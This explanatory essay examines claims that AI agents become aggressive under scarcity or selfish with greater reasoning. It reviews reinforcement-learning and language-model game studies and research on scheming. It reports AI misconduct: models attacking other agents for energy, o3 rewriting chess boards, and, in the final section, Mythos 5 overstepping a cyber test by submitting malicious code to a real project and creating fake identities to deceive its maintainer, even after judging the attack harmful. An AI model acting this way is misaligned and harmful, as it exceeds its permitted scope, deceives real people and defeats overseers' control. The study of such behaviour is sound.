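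A later comparison, *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news*, found that 28% of press releases overstated causation in 2014 and 13% did in 2015, after the first study was widely publicized. The drop may be due to chance or something else, and the smaller fall in exaggerated news was not significant.

A company controls its research blog, as a university controls its press releases. Both put technical papers into plainer language, and reporters in a hurry may read nothing else. DeepMind's post carried the names of all five of the paper's authors, so they bear at least as much responsibility for it as university scientists do for a press release. A company also has products and a reputation to promote, which could make exaggeration more tempting, but we can't tell from health research by how much.

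The wording of the DeepMind story doesn't follow the pattern that Sumner and colleagues found. The blog post was milder than the paper and left out "highly aggressive", "greed" and "fear". WIRED's reporter found the stronger words by going to the paper, which is normally good practice. Measured against the paper, "highly aggressive" wouldn't count as an exaggeration. Attributing feelings to the agents would, and that first appeared in the news coverage.

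The blog post did promise more than the paper. In the paper, Leibo and colleagues wrote that one "could" use their techniques to simulate the effects of interventions in social dilemmas. In the blog post, they wrote that such models "give us the unique ability" to test policies on simulated systems of agents, "both human and artificial". They also hoped to "better understand and control" the economy and traffic. They seem to have meant that models could help people manage these systems better. The Bloomberg story turned this into computer intelligence that someone might deploy "to manage complex systems such as an economy". "Control" was an unlucky word in a post about AI and probably contributed to the articles about AI running the traffic.

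### Evidence from AI news

The closest comparison for AI research is *AnthroScore* (2024), which introduced an automatic measure of how much a text's wording treats a technology as human. The researchers applied it to the abstracts of about 600,000 papers in computer science and statistics and 55,000 on language technology, and to about 14,000 headlines from news articles that cited these papers. The headlines scored much higher than the abstracts.

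Comparing the DeepMind paper's abstract with the headlines may not show where their wording came from. The abstract mentions "conflict", "self-interested" agents and their "strategic intentions", but not aggression, greed or fear. Anyone who read only the abstract and the headlines would conclude that journalists had made up "highly aggressive", but the phrase appears in the paper's results section. The comparison also leaves out blog posts and interviews.

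Researchers also describe AI in human terms more often than they used to. *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* (2025) reports that the share of computer science abstracts with anthropomorphic sentences rose steadily between January 2023 and October 2024, especially in work on language models. Journalists who stick closely to a paper's wording are therefore more likely now to pick up such language from it.

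It is less clear how much journalists depend on what AI companies tell them. The Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* cites several studies in which coverage tended to follow the industry's lead. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes more critical coverage in three newspapers in the United States, the Netherlands and Brazil between 2020 and 2023. Broad studies of tone like these can't show where a particular exaggeration began. To find that out, researchers would need to use Sumner and colleagues' method and trace each claim from the paper through the company's announcement to the news.

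*Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026) makes a stronger accusation, that anthropomorphic language helps produce the misunderstandings on which hype depends. The effect is easy to see in the 2017 coverage, but "strategic" poorly describes what DeepMind's researchers did. They left "highly aggressive" out of the blog post, which was the obvious place for it if they had wanted alarming headlines.

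## Have later experiments shown that scarcity or greater ability makes agents attack each other?

Later experiments show that scarcity can lead agents to attack each other, but not that it generally does. They give even less support to the claim that more capable AI is more selfish. Agents' rewards, the agents they had trained with and, for language models, their instructions also affected how often they attacked or cooperated.

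### A game in which the apples could run out

The apples in Gathering always grew back. Later in 2017, *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, by Perolat, Leibo and colleagues, tested what happens when agents can destroy the supply. Twelve DQN agents picked apples in a large orchard where apples grew back faster if there were more apples nearby. If the agents picked every apple in an area, none grew back there until the next game. Each agent gained by picking quickly, but if they all did so, the apples soon ran out.

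One hit from the beam removes an agent for 25 steps. As in Gathering, hitting another agent earns no points.

The researchers tracked four measures. Efficiency is the group's total harvest, and equality is how evenly the agents share it. Sustainability is the average time at which agents collect their apples, so it is low if they eat everything early. Peace is the average number of agents not in a time-out. Unlike the beam-use rate in Gathering, peace falls only when a shot hits.

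In the first 900 or so games, the agents learned to find apples and largely stopped using the beam, which brought them no benefit. They then became so quick at picking that they emptied the orchard about halfway through each game. At the worst point, they collected less than half as many apples as at the start of training, when they moved at random. After about 1,500 games, they were tagging each other increasingly often, and the harvest recovered to slightly above its original level.

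Tagging helped because a tagged agent can't pick apples. In a hypothetical case where each of the twelve agents spends 25 of every 100 steps in a time-out, only nine on average are picking at any moment, which gives the apples more time to grow back. When the researchers disabled the beam, the agents learned much less sustainable behaviour.

The results from Perolat and colleagues partly support the claim about scarcity. They report that agents first learned to tag each other when apples were very scarce, but then learned to do so when apples were more plentiful too. Late in training, when the apples lasted through the whole game, tagging was still increasing and was more common than in the earlier games where the apples ran out.

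Tagging also affected who got the apples. In one experiment, only one of the twelve agents could use the beam. It kept the others out of part of the orchard and collected more apples than they did, while they used up the apples everywhere else. On maps with walls, where an agent could guard a single entrance, the agents' harvests became more unequal.

When the researchers mixed agents that tagged with agents that did not, the taggers collected more apples whatever the mix, but the group collected the most when seven agents did not tag.

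### When the beam became a fine

*Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) used a similar orchard game, called Harvest, with five agents and a different beam. A hit took 50 points from the target and 1 from the shooter, and the target stayed in the game. An apple was still worth 1 point.

The researchers then gave some agents a dislike of falling behind, which they compare to envy. In its simplest form, the reward these agents learn from is:

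own points − α × (average amount by which the other agents are ahead)

An agent that is behind or level counts as zero in the average. The researchers got their strongest results with α, the weight on envy, set to 5.

An invented example shows why such an agent might fire. One agent has picked 10 apples and the other four have picked 2 each. For an envious agent with 2 apples, the average lead of the others is 8 ÷ 4 = 2, so its reward is 2 − 5 × 2 = −8. If it fines the leader, the leader drops to −40 and the envious agent to 1. The other three are now ahead of it by 1 point each, an average of 0.75, so its reward is 1 − 5 × 0.75 = −2.75. It has paid a point and is still better off by its own measure. For an agent without envy, the same shot is simply a loss of 1 point. (In the actual game, agents compare recent rewards, which count for less as time passes.)

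One envious agent among five was enough to make the harvest much more sustainable. The group ate more apples and scored higher than a group of ordinary agents, but fines cancelled much of the gain. Each hit takes 51 points from the group's total, while each apple adds one.

Hughes and colleagues conclude that the envious agent polices agents that pick too much. This is plausible because an agent that picks quickly is likely to be ahead. The benefit also disappeared when they delayed the envy signal so that it no longer coincided with the overpicking, which supports their explanation. But they measured apples, scores and sustainability, not how often the beam hit the agents that had picked too much. They assume in their mathematical argument that it mostly hit those agents.

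Perolat and colleagues treat beam hits as conflict and a loss of peace, while Hughes and colleagues treat them as punishment that sustains cooperation. The beams had different effects on their targets, but in both games hitting other agents helped to preserve the apples. A reader could not tell from the number of hits alone whether the beam was protecting a shared resource or helping one agent to keep it.

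In the game Cleanup, agents have to clean a river before apples will grow. A dislike of being ahead, which the researchers compare to guilt, helped in this game, but envy did not. In groups of five agents with this dislike, two regularly did the cleaning.

### Competition without scarcity

Learning agents can compete even when nothing is scarce. In *Multiagent cooperation and competition with deep reinforcement learning*, Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues (2017) trained pairs of DQN agents on Pong, a video game in which two players hit a ball back and forth with paddles. An agent that missed the ball always lost a point. The researchers varied only the reward for the agent that hit the ball past its opponent.

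With a reward of +1, the agents competed. They learned to return fast balls, often at an angle so that the ball bounced off the walls. With a reward of −1, both agents lost a point whenever either one missed. They learned to face each other at the top edge of the screen and hit the ball straight back and forth. They also learned not to serve, since they could only lose points in a rally.

Tampuu and colleagues suggest using the number of wall bounces per hit to estimate "aggressive play". This number stayed high as long as scoring earned zero or more points, and tended to fall as the penalty for scoring grew. "Aggressive" here means hitting the ball at an angle, in a game with no weapon and no resource that can run out.

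In Robohub's *How friendly is your AI?*, members of the team wrote that the change from competition to cooperation was smooth, but the journal article reports a sudden increase in the length of rallies.

Tampuu and colleagues released a first version of the study in November 2015, more than a year before journalists wrote about DeepMind's Gathering agents. That version showed that the same kind of learner could compete or cooperate, depending on its rewards.

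An agent's training partners can also affect how aggressive it becomes. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) describes a collection of test games, including one in which agents claim territory and can zap each other. For this game, the researchers trained some agents with ordinary rewards alongside others that had an incentive to zap destructively. The agents with ordinary rewards also became fairly aggressive, though they still mainly claimed territory.

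### Language models that could kill for energy

More recent studies use large language models, which are neural networks trained on huge amounts of text. Agents in Gathering began with random moves and learned only from collecting apples, whereas a language model has finished its training before the game begins. Researchers describe the situation in a written prompt, and the model replies with an action. Its choice may reflect the text it learned from, its developer's later adjustments or the prompt.

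Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, tested eight models in a grid world based on Sugarscape, a simulation of agents gathering resources. Agents use energy at every step and die when it runs out. They can collect energy, share it, or kill another agent and take its energy.

In the harshest test, two agents started next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no food. Standing still used 1 unit per step, so each could survive for about 20 steps, or about 40 if it killed the other immediately. The researchers ran the test with their default prompt and again with one added sentence that described the model as a player in a simulation game.

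| Model | Attacked, default prompt | Attacked, "game" prompt | Shared, default prompt | Shared, "game" prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.3% | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 16.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% | 83.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
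| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Masumori and Ikegami report attack rates of over 80% "in the strongest models", but only GPT-4o reached that level, and five of the eight models never attacked. They also write that larger models are more aggressive, but those five include GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, which they count among the larger models.

The samples are also tiny. All the rates are multiples of one-sixth, and the reported averages and spreads for sharing fit six trials per model and prompt. GPT-4o therefore attacked in five of six trials with the default prompt and in one of six with the "game" prompt. If the extra sentence in the "game" prompt made no difference, a gap at least that large would still appear by chance about one time in twelve.

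The test can't show that scarcity caused the attacks, because the researchers don't report repeating it with food on the grid. They ran a longer simulation with food, and GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash also sometimes attacked in it. But that simulation had up to 60 agents, so it differed from the two-agent test in much more than the food supply.

The prompt also made attacking an obvious option. It told the models that they could "attack and kill other agents" to get their energy, and the reply form had a line for naming a target. Masumori and Ikegami tried milder wording, such as "attack" without "kill", and saw similar behaviour. The attacks therefore probably didn't depend on the word "kill", but they don't report a version in which the prompt didn't suggest attacking at all.

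Masumori and Ikegami infer that the models absorbed something like a survival instinct from human writing. Another of their tests is hard to explain with a single instinct. They told models to fetch treasure from beyond a poison zone and warned that entering it would soon kill them. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had attacked in half its trials, obeyed every time, while GPT-4o obeyed in only a third of trials. The researchers leave open whether the models form real goals or reproduce patterns from text.

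Some of the replies resemble the 2017 headlines. One attacking agent wrote, "Apologies, but I need energy to survive. Initiating attack." In their example prompt, the researchers ask the agent to describe its "thoughts and feelings", so such replies are weak evidence that a model has either.

### Does less food mean more harm?

Other studies of language models tested the effect of scarcity more directly, with mixed results. *Survival at Any Cost?* (2025) compared scarce, moderate and abundant resources in a simulation where agents could exploit humans. Some models almost never exploited them, while others did so up to 36 times in one simulation, even when resources were abundant.

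*The Energy Society* (2026) halved the number of jobs from which agents could earn energy, from 12 to 6 a round. The researchers expected the agents to struggle, but two did better than before in the cooperative version of the game, possibly because they spent less energy deciding what to do. This result shows how well the agents coped with scarcity, not whether it made them attack each other.

The clearest link between scarcity and bad behaviour comes from a trading simulation in *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026). Agents that were low on stock had 1.58 times the usual odds of sending a "misaligned" message, such as one that misstated something to another trader. If 10% of messages from well-stocked agents were misaligned, about 15% of messages from agents low on stock would be.

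When the researchers used other AI models to do the classifying, the odds ratio fell to 1.36 or 1.31, and the margins of error included the possibility of no effect. The researchers also can't tell whether agents that were short of stock misled others to get goods or just checked their facts less carefully.

Agents facing the same scarcity can behave differently if their prompts differ. In one simulation from *Why Are We Moral?* (2025), an agent was prompted to put its own survival and reproduction first, but not to attack agents of its own type. The agent still described one of them as a dangerous competitor and attacked without provocation. Agents with a moral prompt formed a coalition in the same simulation. This single case shows only that scarcity doesn't determine the outcome by itself.

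Scarcity can also cause harm when agents have no way to attack each other. In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, Johnson (2026) had seven small language models compete for a resource that only a few could use at once. When capacity was scarce, mixing different models and letting each one learn made it more likely that too many would try to use the resource at the same time and overload it.

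### Do models that reason share less?

*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) tested whether greater ability makes models less cooperative. It compared ordinary language models with reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering. The title comes from a 2012 study in which people who decided faster were more likely to cooperate.

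In their prisoner's dilemma, two players start with 100 points each. A player can keep the points or give them to the other, who receives double. If both give, each ends with 200. If both keep, each has 100. If only one gives, the giver has nothing and the other has 300.

In Li and Shirado's public goods game, four players can each put 100 points into a shared pot. The pot doubles and all four split it equally, so a player who puts in 100 points gets back only 50 points from that contribution. If all four contribute, each gets 200 points back. Li and Shirado ran each game 100 times per model.

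| Models compared | Cooperated in prisoner's dilemma | Cooperated in public goods game |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 (reasoning) | 95% → 16% | 96% → 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 96% → 3% | 100% → 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 → R1 (reasoning) | 3% → 0% | 23% → 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet → with extended thinking | 100% → 96% | 99% → 93% |

The reasoning version cooperated less in every pair, but the size of the drop varied widely. Claude's cooperation barely fell. DeepSeek-V3 hardly cooperated even without explicit reasoning, so a model doesn't need such reasoning to keep its points.

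Two models in a pair may also differ in their training, so Li and Shirado made GPT-4o itself reason in steps. Its cooperation in the public goods game fell from 96% with no extra steps to 33% with fifteen. This is stronger evidence because the model stayed the same. However, GPT-4o wrote its own steps, and in Li and Shirado's example the last one was to "consider uncertainty and ensure self-interest". Some of the drop may therefore come from the content of the steps.

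Keeping the points is also the standard answer to a game played once. In the prisoner's dilemma above, it earns 100 points more whatever the other player does. The prompts didn't tell the models what to aim for, and described everything beyond the rules, including future interaction, as uncertain. A model that treats the question as arithmetic will keep its points. Li and Shirado measured that choice and interpreted it as "greed".

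None of these choices is an attack. The closest was punishment in two games, where a model could give up 6 points to take 30 from a player who had refused to share or had taken points from someone else. The reasoning model o1 punished less often than GPT-4o did, in 4% of trials compared with 13% when the model itself was the victim, and in 59% compared with 98% when another player was. Results for the other developers' models were mixed. Li and Shirado write that o1 does not make openly offensive decisions and "simply withdraws" from helping.

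The researchers also had groups of four play the public goods game for ten rounds. Groups made up only of GPT-4o kept cooperating almost all the time, while groups made up only of o1 cooperated about 20% of the time. In groups with two of each, cooperation fell below 50%, so o1 reduced GPT-4o's cooperation more than GPT-4o increased o1's.

The reported earnings are harder to interpret than the cooperation rates, which are safer to rely on. Groups of GPT-4o averaged 3,932 points and groups of o1 averaged 740, a more than fivefold gap, but under the published rules a group that always contributes can earn only twice as much as one that never does.

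Li and Shirado also found that o1 cooperated somewhat more when it started with more points. This slightly supports the claim about scarcity, though it concerns sharing rather than attacks.

### "Selfish" headlines in 2025

The publicity for this study resembled that of 2017. SciTechDaily's *AI Is Learning to Be Selfish, Study Warns* (2025) had a stock picture labelled "Evil Red Robot". Digital Trends' *Your friendly neighbourhood AI just got smart and surprisingly selfish* said that the smarter we make AI, the more selfish it gets. The SciTechDaily headline turned a research result into a warning, as the Express had done with the Gathering story. "Learning" was also wrong, because Li and Shirado tested finished models and did not train any.

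This time, though, the strong language came more directly from the researchers. The paper's title included "greed", a word DeepMind's blog post had avoided, and SciTechDaily credits its article to Carnegie Mellon University, where Li and Shirado work.

The 2025 coverage also included numbers, which the stories about Gathering lacked. Digital Watch's *When AI LLMs ‘think’ more, groups suffer, CMU study finds* gave cooperation rates of 96% and 20%. Those rates are for OpenAI's models, and a reader who saw Claude's 99% and 93% would have formed a very different impression.

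Some coverage was more careful. ScienceBlog used "may" in its headline, *Smarter AI Models May Be Selfish, Worse Team Players*, and PsyPost's *Smarter AI models show more selfish behavior* explained that the study drew on research into fast and slow human decisions. Shirado made a narrower claim to the Pittsburgh news site TribLive, that smarter AI is "not always smarter for all domains".

### Results from 2026

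A much larger study contradicts the general claim that smarter models are more selfish. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven developers in 38 games. In repeated prisoner's dilemmas, cooperation ranged from 1.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The company that developed a model was a better predictor of its cooperation than the model's size, generation or reasoning ability.

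Cooperation fell from 50.3% to 1.5% across several generations of OpenAI's small models, but rose from 8.3% to 56.8% across generations of Google's. Anthropic's larger models cooperated about 70% of the time and its small ones about 40%. If ability by itself made models selfish, these trends should look more alike.

Affonso attributes the differences to how each company trains its models. That is a reasonable guess, but the study compared finished models and did not vary their training. Affonso also exaggerates one result, writing that GPT-5 Mini defects 33 times more often than GPT-4o Mini. In the study, GPT-4o Mini cooperated 50.3% of the time and GPT-5 Mini 6.3%, so the defection rate less than doubled.

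Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, found that six recent models consistently defected in dilemmas played once. The models were instructed to pursue selfish goals, which may explain much of this. The summary of *CoopEval* for general readers begins with the concern that "smarter AI models tend to behave more selfishly", although in these games the models defected regardless of their size or whether they used reasoning.

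Reasoning may instead make models more responsive to the situation. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (de Melo, Feng and colleagues, October 2026) compared three older models with three newer reasoning models over 20 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. The reasoning models based their choices mainly on their partner's play and reputation. In another game, where cooperating was always the player's best choice, they cooperated almost every time. The newer models also differ in their training data and safety tuning, so reasoning may not be the only cause.

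DeepSeek-R1 never cooperated in Li and Shirado's prisoner's dilemma or public goods game. But *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025) had agents manage a shared resource, and in one comparison DeepSeek-R1's groups survived significantly longer than those of any other model. The agents in that study had prompts that made them altruistic or selfish, so the result doesn't show what the model would do without such a prompt.

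In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), models that answered questions about the resource correctly did not always make it last. OpenAI's o3 did well at both, while o4-mini answered several kinds of question almost perfectly but still used up the resource sooner.

Giving a model more past rounds can also reduce cooperation. In *The Memory Curse* (2026), Llama 4 Scout always contributed in a public goods game when it was given no history, but only about 70% of the time when it was given 80 past rounds. Llama 3.3 contributed essentially every time in both cases.

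Tewolde and colleagues also changed the rules to see what would restore cooperation. Contracts, in which players agree to pay each other for particular actions, and a mediator that players could trust to choose for them worked best. Repeated play helped much less when partners kept changing. The models still had selfish goals, but under these rules cooperating could be the best way to pursue them.

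## When is it correct to call a learned policy aggressive?

Hitting another player with a beam was an act of conflict in one of DeepMind's later games and a punishment that protected the apples in another, so we can't tell whether an agent is aggressive just by counting hits. The answer also depends on what "aggressive" means, and people use the word in at least three ways.

Suppose a footballer commits five fouls a match, while most players in her position commit one. A commentator who calls her aggressive may mean only that she fouls more than they do. The referee has to decide whether she meant to hurt the striker she brought down. A club thinking of signing her will ask whether she plays like this for any coach and against any opponent. She could foul this often without ever meaning to hurt anyone, and she might foul much less in a team that defends differently.

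| Meaning | A policy is aggressive if … | Do agents trained with scarce apples qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern | it produces certain acts more often than other policies do | Yes |
| Aim | it acts in order to harm another | Nothing in the 2017 study supports this |
| Disposition | it attacks in many different situations and goes on doing so | Unknown |

Leibo and colleagues defined aggressiveness as a pattern of behavior and measured it. In their notation, it is a function that gives every policy a single number, but in practice the number also depends on the game and the rival. An agent that fires only when it sees a red square straight ahead will fire less often on a larger grid, or against a rival that keeps its distance, even though its rule for choosing actions hasn't changed. Calling a policy aggressive is therefore short for saying that it fires often in a particular game against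 particular rivals.

Social psychologists usually define aggression as behaviour intended to harm someone who wants to avoid the harm. By this definition, a punch is aggressive even if it misses, and painful dental work isn't aggressive because the dentist doesn't intend harm. The harm doesn't have to be the final goal. Psychologists call it instrumental aggression when a mugger hits a man to get his wallet, and hostile aggression when someone hits a man out of hatred.

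Tagging in Gathering looks a little like the mugging, since the agent gains from what happens to its rival. But the mugger counts on the blow hurting the victim, while an agent in Gathering chooses by estimating only its own future apples, not the apples its rival will miss. If the programmers had replaced the rival with a mindless red block that drifted around the grid removing apples, an agent could have learned to shoot the block too.

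### What would happen with plenty of apples?

One way to separate the three meanings is to train an agent with scarce apples and then move it to a game with plentiful ones. If "aggressive" describes only a measured pattern, it doesn't predict what the agent will do in the new game, and someone has to count the shots again. An agent that aimed to harm its rival should keep shooting even when it gets fewer apples as a result. In the earlier invented example, the agent gives up 2 apples with each tag when there are plenty for both. An agent with an aggressive disposition should also keep shooting, including against new rivals and in other games.

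But continued shooting would not be enough to show that the agent aims to harm. A trained network links images to actions, and after 40 million steps of scarcity it may fire at a red square out of something like habit. So the test would need a second stage in which the agent keeps learning in the richer game. The rival in that stage should be peaceful, because an agent that faces a shooter has a reason to shoot first even when there are enough apples for everyone.

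| What the agent does in the richer game | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Stops firing straight away | Its firing depended on how many apples it could see |
| Keeps firing, then stops after more training | A habit that no longer paid |
| Keeps firing however long it trains | A lasting disposition, and possibly an aim to harm |

The middle outcome seems most likely. Agents trained from the start with very plentiful apples didn't learn to tag, so further training should gradually lower the estimated value of firing. The agent's initial behavior is harder to guess, because it would have seen few screens full of apples.

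Leibo and colleagues ran part of this test while filling in their payoff tables, when they put agents trained with scarce apples into games with more apples. They published the types of social dilemma that resulted but not how often the agents fired their beams, and their chart doesn't show which type came from which supply of apples. Counting the beams fired in those games would have shown whether "highly aggressive" described the agents wherever they played or only in the conditions they had trained in.

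### Three replies from February 2017

Loukides wrote in his O'Reilly column that we learn "nothing at all" from the experiment. He argued that nobody should be surprised when an AI fires lasers at its opponents in a game that allows it, and that the AI has no reason to work out for itself that shooting is wrong.

But every agent in Gathering was allowed to fire, so permission can't explain why some learned to fire far less than others. Loukides could reply that agents obviously shoot when doing so earns them more points. That is closer to the truth, but it doesn't explain why agents with small networks fired less than agents with large ones in the same game with the same rewards. The finding was how firing varied across conditions, and Loukides discussed only the fact that some agents fired.

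Although he had just called the experiment uninformative, he also wrote that it suggests a computer will shoot only as part of "an efficient strategy for winning" and not from reflex, fear or fun. He was right that nothing in the study points to fear or fun. Reflex is harder to rule out, because Leibo and colleagues offered their agents as a model of habitual behaviour. "Efficient" is also doubtful when the game is a social dilemma, because mutual shooting then leaves both agents worse off.

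Loukides advised against giving AIs guns, and his advice is better than his argument. Without a beam, no agent could have tagged another. But a designer has to recognise in advance which ability could be used as a gun, and removing it can have drawbacks. When Perolat and colleagues disabled the beam in their orchard game, the agents used up the apples faster.

In its post, the Utrecht group REINS warned readers not to credit the program with compassion or morality just because it had learned to cooperate. It concluded that, for now, we can say only that the program "optimises a function". The warning was sensible, but we can say much more than that. Two agents may learn from the same reward, one point per apple, and one may shoot often while the other hardly shoots. "Optimises a function" is true of both, so the phrase doesn't distinguish them or help us predict what either will do.

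It isn't quite accurate, since the small networks apparently never learned to aim well enough to benefit from the beam. REINS also swapped the results of the two games. If the reverse of a result looks "fairly obvious", the actual result can't have been obvious from the rules.

Ken Payne's reply in Defence in Depth is the strongest. Payne argued that human cooperation comes from a long history of war between groups. He cited Frederick Lanchester's "square law" of 1916, under which the strength of a force that can concentrate its fire grows with the square of its numbers, so twice as many fighters are four times as strong. Groups whose members stuck together therefore had a large advantage, and in Payne's account, humans developed empathy and a readiness to trust their own side over hundreds of thousands of years. None of this applies to two programs collecting apples, which have no group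 and no evolutionary history of surviving in one.

Payne still saw cause for concern, because groups of AI systems will face scarce resources, may fight over them and will need to anticipate what others will do. He accepted the pattern of conflict and its strategic logic without attributing human motives to the agents. He was slightly generous in calling their choices "rational" decisions about individual gain, since the agents didn't compare the results of fighting and cooperating before choosing. They also didn't need to anticipate what others would do, since an agent in Gathering can learn to hit a moving rival without understanding what the rival is trying to do.

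### Does an agent have goals if goals predict what it does?

If the agents' reasons differ from ours, we can ask whether they have reasons at all. The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave an influential answer in *The Intentional Stance* (1987). In principle, we could predict a chess computer's next move from the physics of its circuits or from its design, but it is usually much easier to assume that the computer wants to win, knows the position and will choose a good move. Dennett calls this the intentional stance. He holds that if we can reliably predict a system's behaviour this way, there is no deeper fact about whether it "really" has beliefs and goals.

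By this standard, "the agent wants apples" does well in Gathering. It predicts more firing when apples are scarce or removals are long, and little firing when apples are plentiful. "The agent wants to hurt its rival" predicts firing at every level of abundance, which did not happen. "The agent is afraid of losing" attributes a feeling to the agent but adds no successful prediction. Dennett's defence of goal language therefore supports saying that these agents seek apples, but not that they seek to harm.

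Even the apple goal doesn't predict everything. Agents with small networks "want" apples as much as agents with large ones, yet they tag less. An observer could account for this by adding that they lack skill. That wouldn't help if an agent moved to the richer game and kept shooting even though it collected fewer apples as a result. We would then predict its behaviour correctly from its training history but not from its goal, so by Dennett's own standard it would be better to explain the behaviour by the agent's design.

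Cognitive scientists often require more than good predictions before they attribute a mental ability to an animal. In *Apply rich psychological terms in AI with care*, Shevlin and Halina (2019) argue that AI researchers should know and respect those standards. They accept "memory" and "learning" as descriptions of machines, but are concerned about the use of what they call rich psychological concepts, such as agency, awareness and theory of mind (the ability to attribute beliefs and wishes to others).

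One of Shevlin and Halina's examples is a neural network that learned to predict agents by watching them move around a simple grid. It passed a false-belief test, which psychologists use to check whether a child understands that someone else can be mistaken. Shevlin and Halina admire the result but say psychologists would describe the network as reading behaviour, not minds. Researchers had faced the same ambiguity with chimpanzees after 1978. A chimpanzee might succeed by following a rule such as "others go to the box where they last saw food". Psychologists responded by designing experiments in which a rule about behaviour and an understanding of minds would lead to different choices. Moving an agent to a game with more apples would similarly test whether "aggressive" is the right word, since habit and hostility should eventually lead to different behaviour there.

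A second worry of Shevlin and Halina's fits "aggressive" closely, though the word isn't among their examples. Many psychological terms are what philosophers call thick concepts, which both describe and judge. Someone who calls a dog aggressive is partly saying that somebody should do something about it. A thick word can therefore imply blame, as well as an ability nobody has demonstrated, which was the earlier complaint about suggestive definitions. Shevlin and Halina think researchers have a practical interest in avoiding words that invite moral panic or hasty laws, though they don't hold researchers responsible for sensational reporting.

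They add that knowing how a machine produces an output doesn't settle which psychological concept fits it, because scientists still disagree about what underlies these abilities in people. They direct this argument at researchers who attribute too much to machines, but it applies equally to anyone who thinks "it only optimises a function" settles the question.

### Lessons from research on ape language

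A more recent dispute concerns "scheming", which means covertly and strategically pursuing goals that an AI system's developers don't want. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) argues that research on scheming repeats mistakes psychologists made in the 1960s and 1970s, when they tried to teach language to apes. The chimpanzee Washoe learned 132 signs and, on seeing a swan, signed "water bird". Researchers valued such moments but didn't work out how often they would occur by chance. The psychologist Herb Terrace later recorded and analysed his team's sessions with another chimpanzee, Nim. One of Nim's "sentences" was 16 signs long but only repeated a request for an orange. The videos also showed that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it.

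Summerfield and colleagues find similar faults in studies of scheming. Many rely on striking anecdotes or lack control conditions, few define scheming in advance, and their language often attributes more to the models than the results support. In one study, researchers reported how often language models "hacked" chess games against a much stronger program. OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the board in 74% of games, which Summerfield and colleagues accept as hacking. But the study's definition also covered unexpected moves, because the model might be trying to confuse its opponent. A blunder could therefore count as a hack, much as a stray beam in Gathering counts as aggressiveness.

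They also propose changing the cover story. A model that wavers between finishing its work and obeying an order to shut down sounds dangerous. It would not if equally contradictory instructions made it waver between two desserts, though the behaviour may be the same. Similarly, if the beam in Gathering were a ticket that sent the other player to the back of a queue, every number in the study would be unchanged, but "pushy" would seem a better word than "aggressive".

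Judged by these criticisms, the Gathering experiment was sounder than much of the later work on scheming, although it reported no margins of error. Leibo and colleagues counted beams in many games instead of describing a few memorable ones, and they compared agents trained under different conditions.

Summerfield and colleagues answer eight objections they expected from other researchers. One is that a single alarming example is enough when the worst case is a catastrophe. They reply that only repetition can distinguish a tendency from a fluke. If a tennis player wrongly calls one serve out, she may be cheating or mistaken, and an observer would have to watch more serves to tell which. They concede that AI models, unlike chimpanzees, improve every few months, so a study that includes every possible control may be finished too late to be useful.

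Summerfield and colleagues are less convincing on another possible objection, that a model able to scheme is dangerous even if it has no tendency to. They agree that there is a risk but consider it a different order of risk, because "if models are fully compliant, you can tell them what to do". They compare a language model to an actor who plays a gangster on stage, which tells us little about how the actor would treat anyone outside the theatre. A year later, their own institute had a case that could test both ideas.

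### A real software project

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing how well AI models, including Anthropic's language model Claude Mythos 5, could carry out cyberattacks. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model's task was to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The testers had deliberately left internet access on, and the usual cyber safeguards were off. In nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations.

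In the most serious run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press its maintainer to accept the code. The attempt failed. AISI (2026) reported that it caused no real-world harm but called it "still a serious incident". Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) quotes Anthropic describing the conduct as "a severe form of dishonesty".

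That judgement is harsher than "highly aggressive", and it came from the model's own developer, but it still needs evidence. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported in August that the institute's researchers weren't yet sure when the agent had "understood it was taking real world action" or how far it had believed the situation was fictional.

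Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues investigated this for the institute in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). They reran the situation in simulation, so that nothing reached the real internet. They took a summary of the model's work up to the moment before it submitted the code, added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise, and let the model continue. Separately, they asked it whether an attack would be within the rules and whether it would harm anyone.

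After about four insertions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. With all 16 in place, it still attacked in every observed run. With an additional section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could be from about 3% to 31%.

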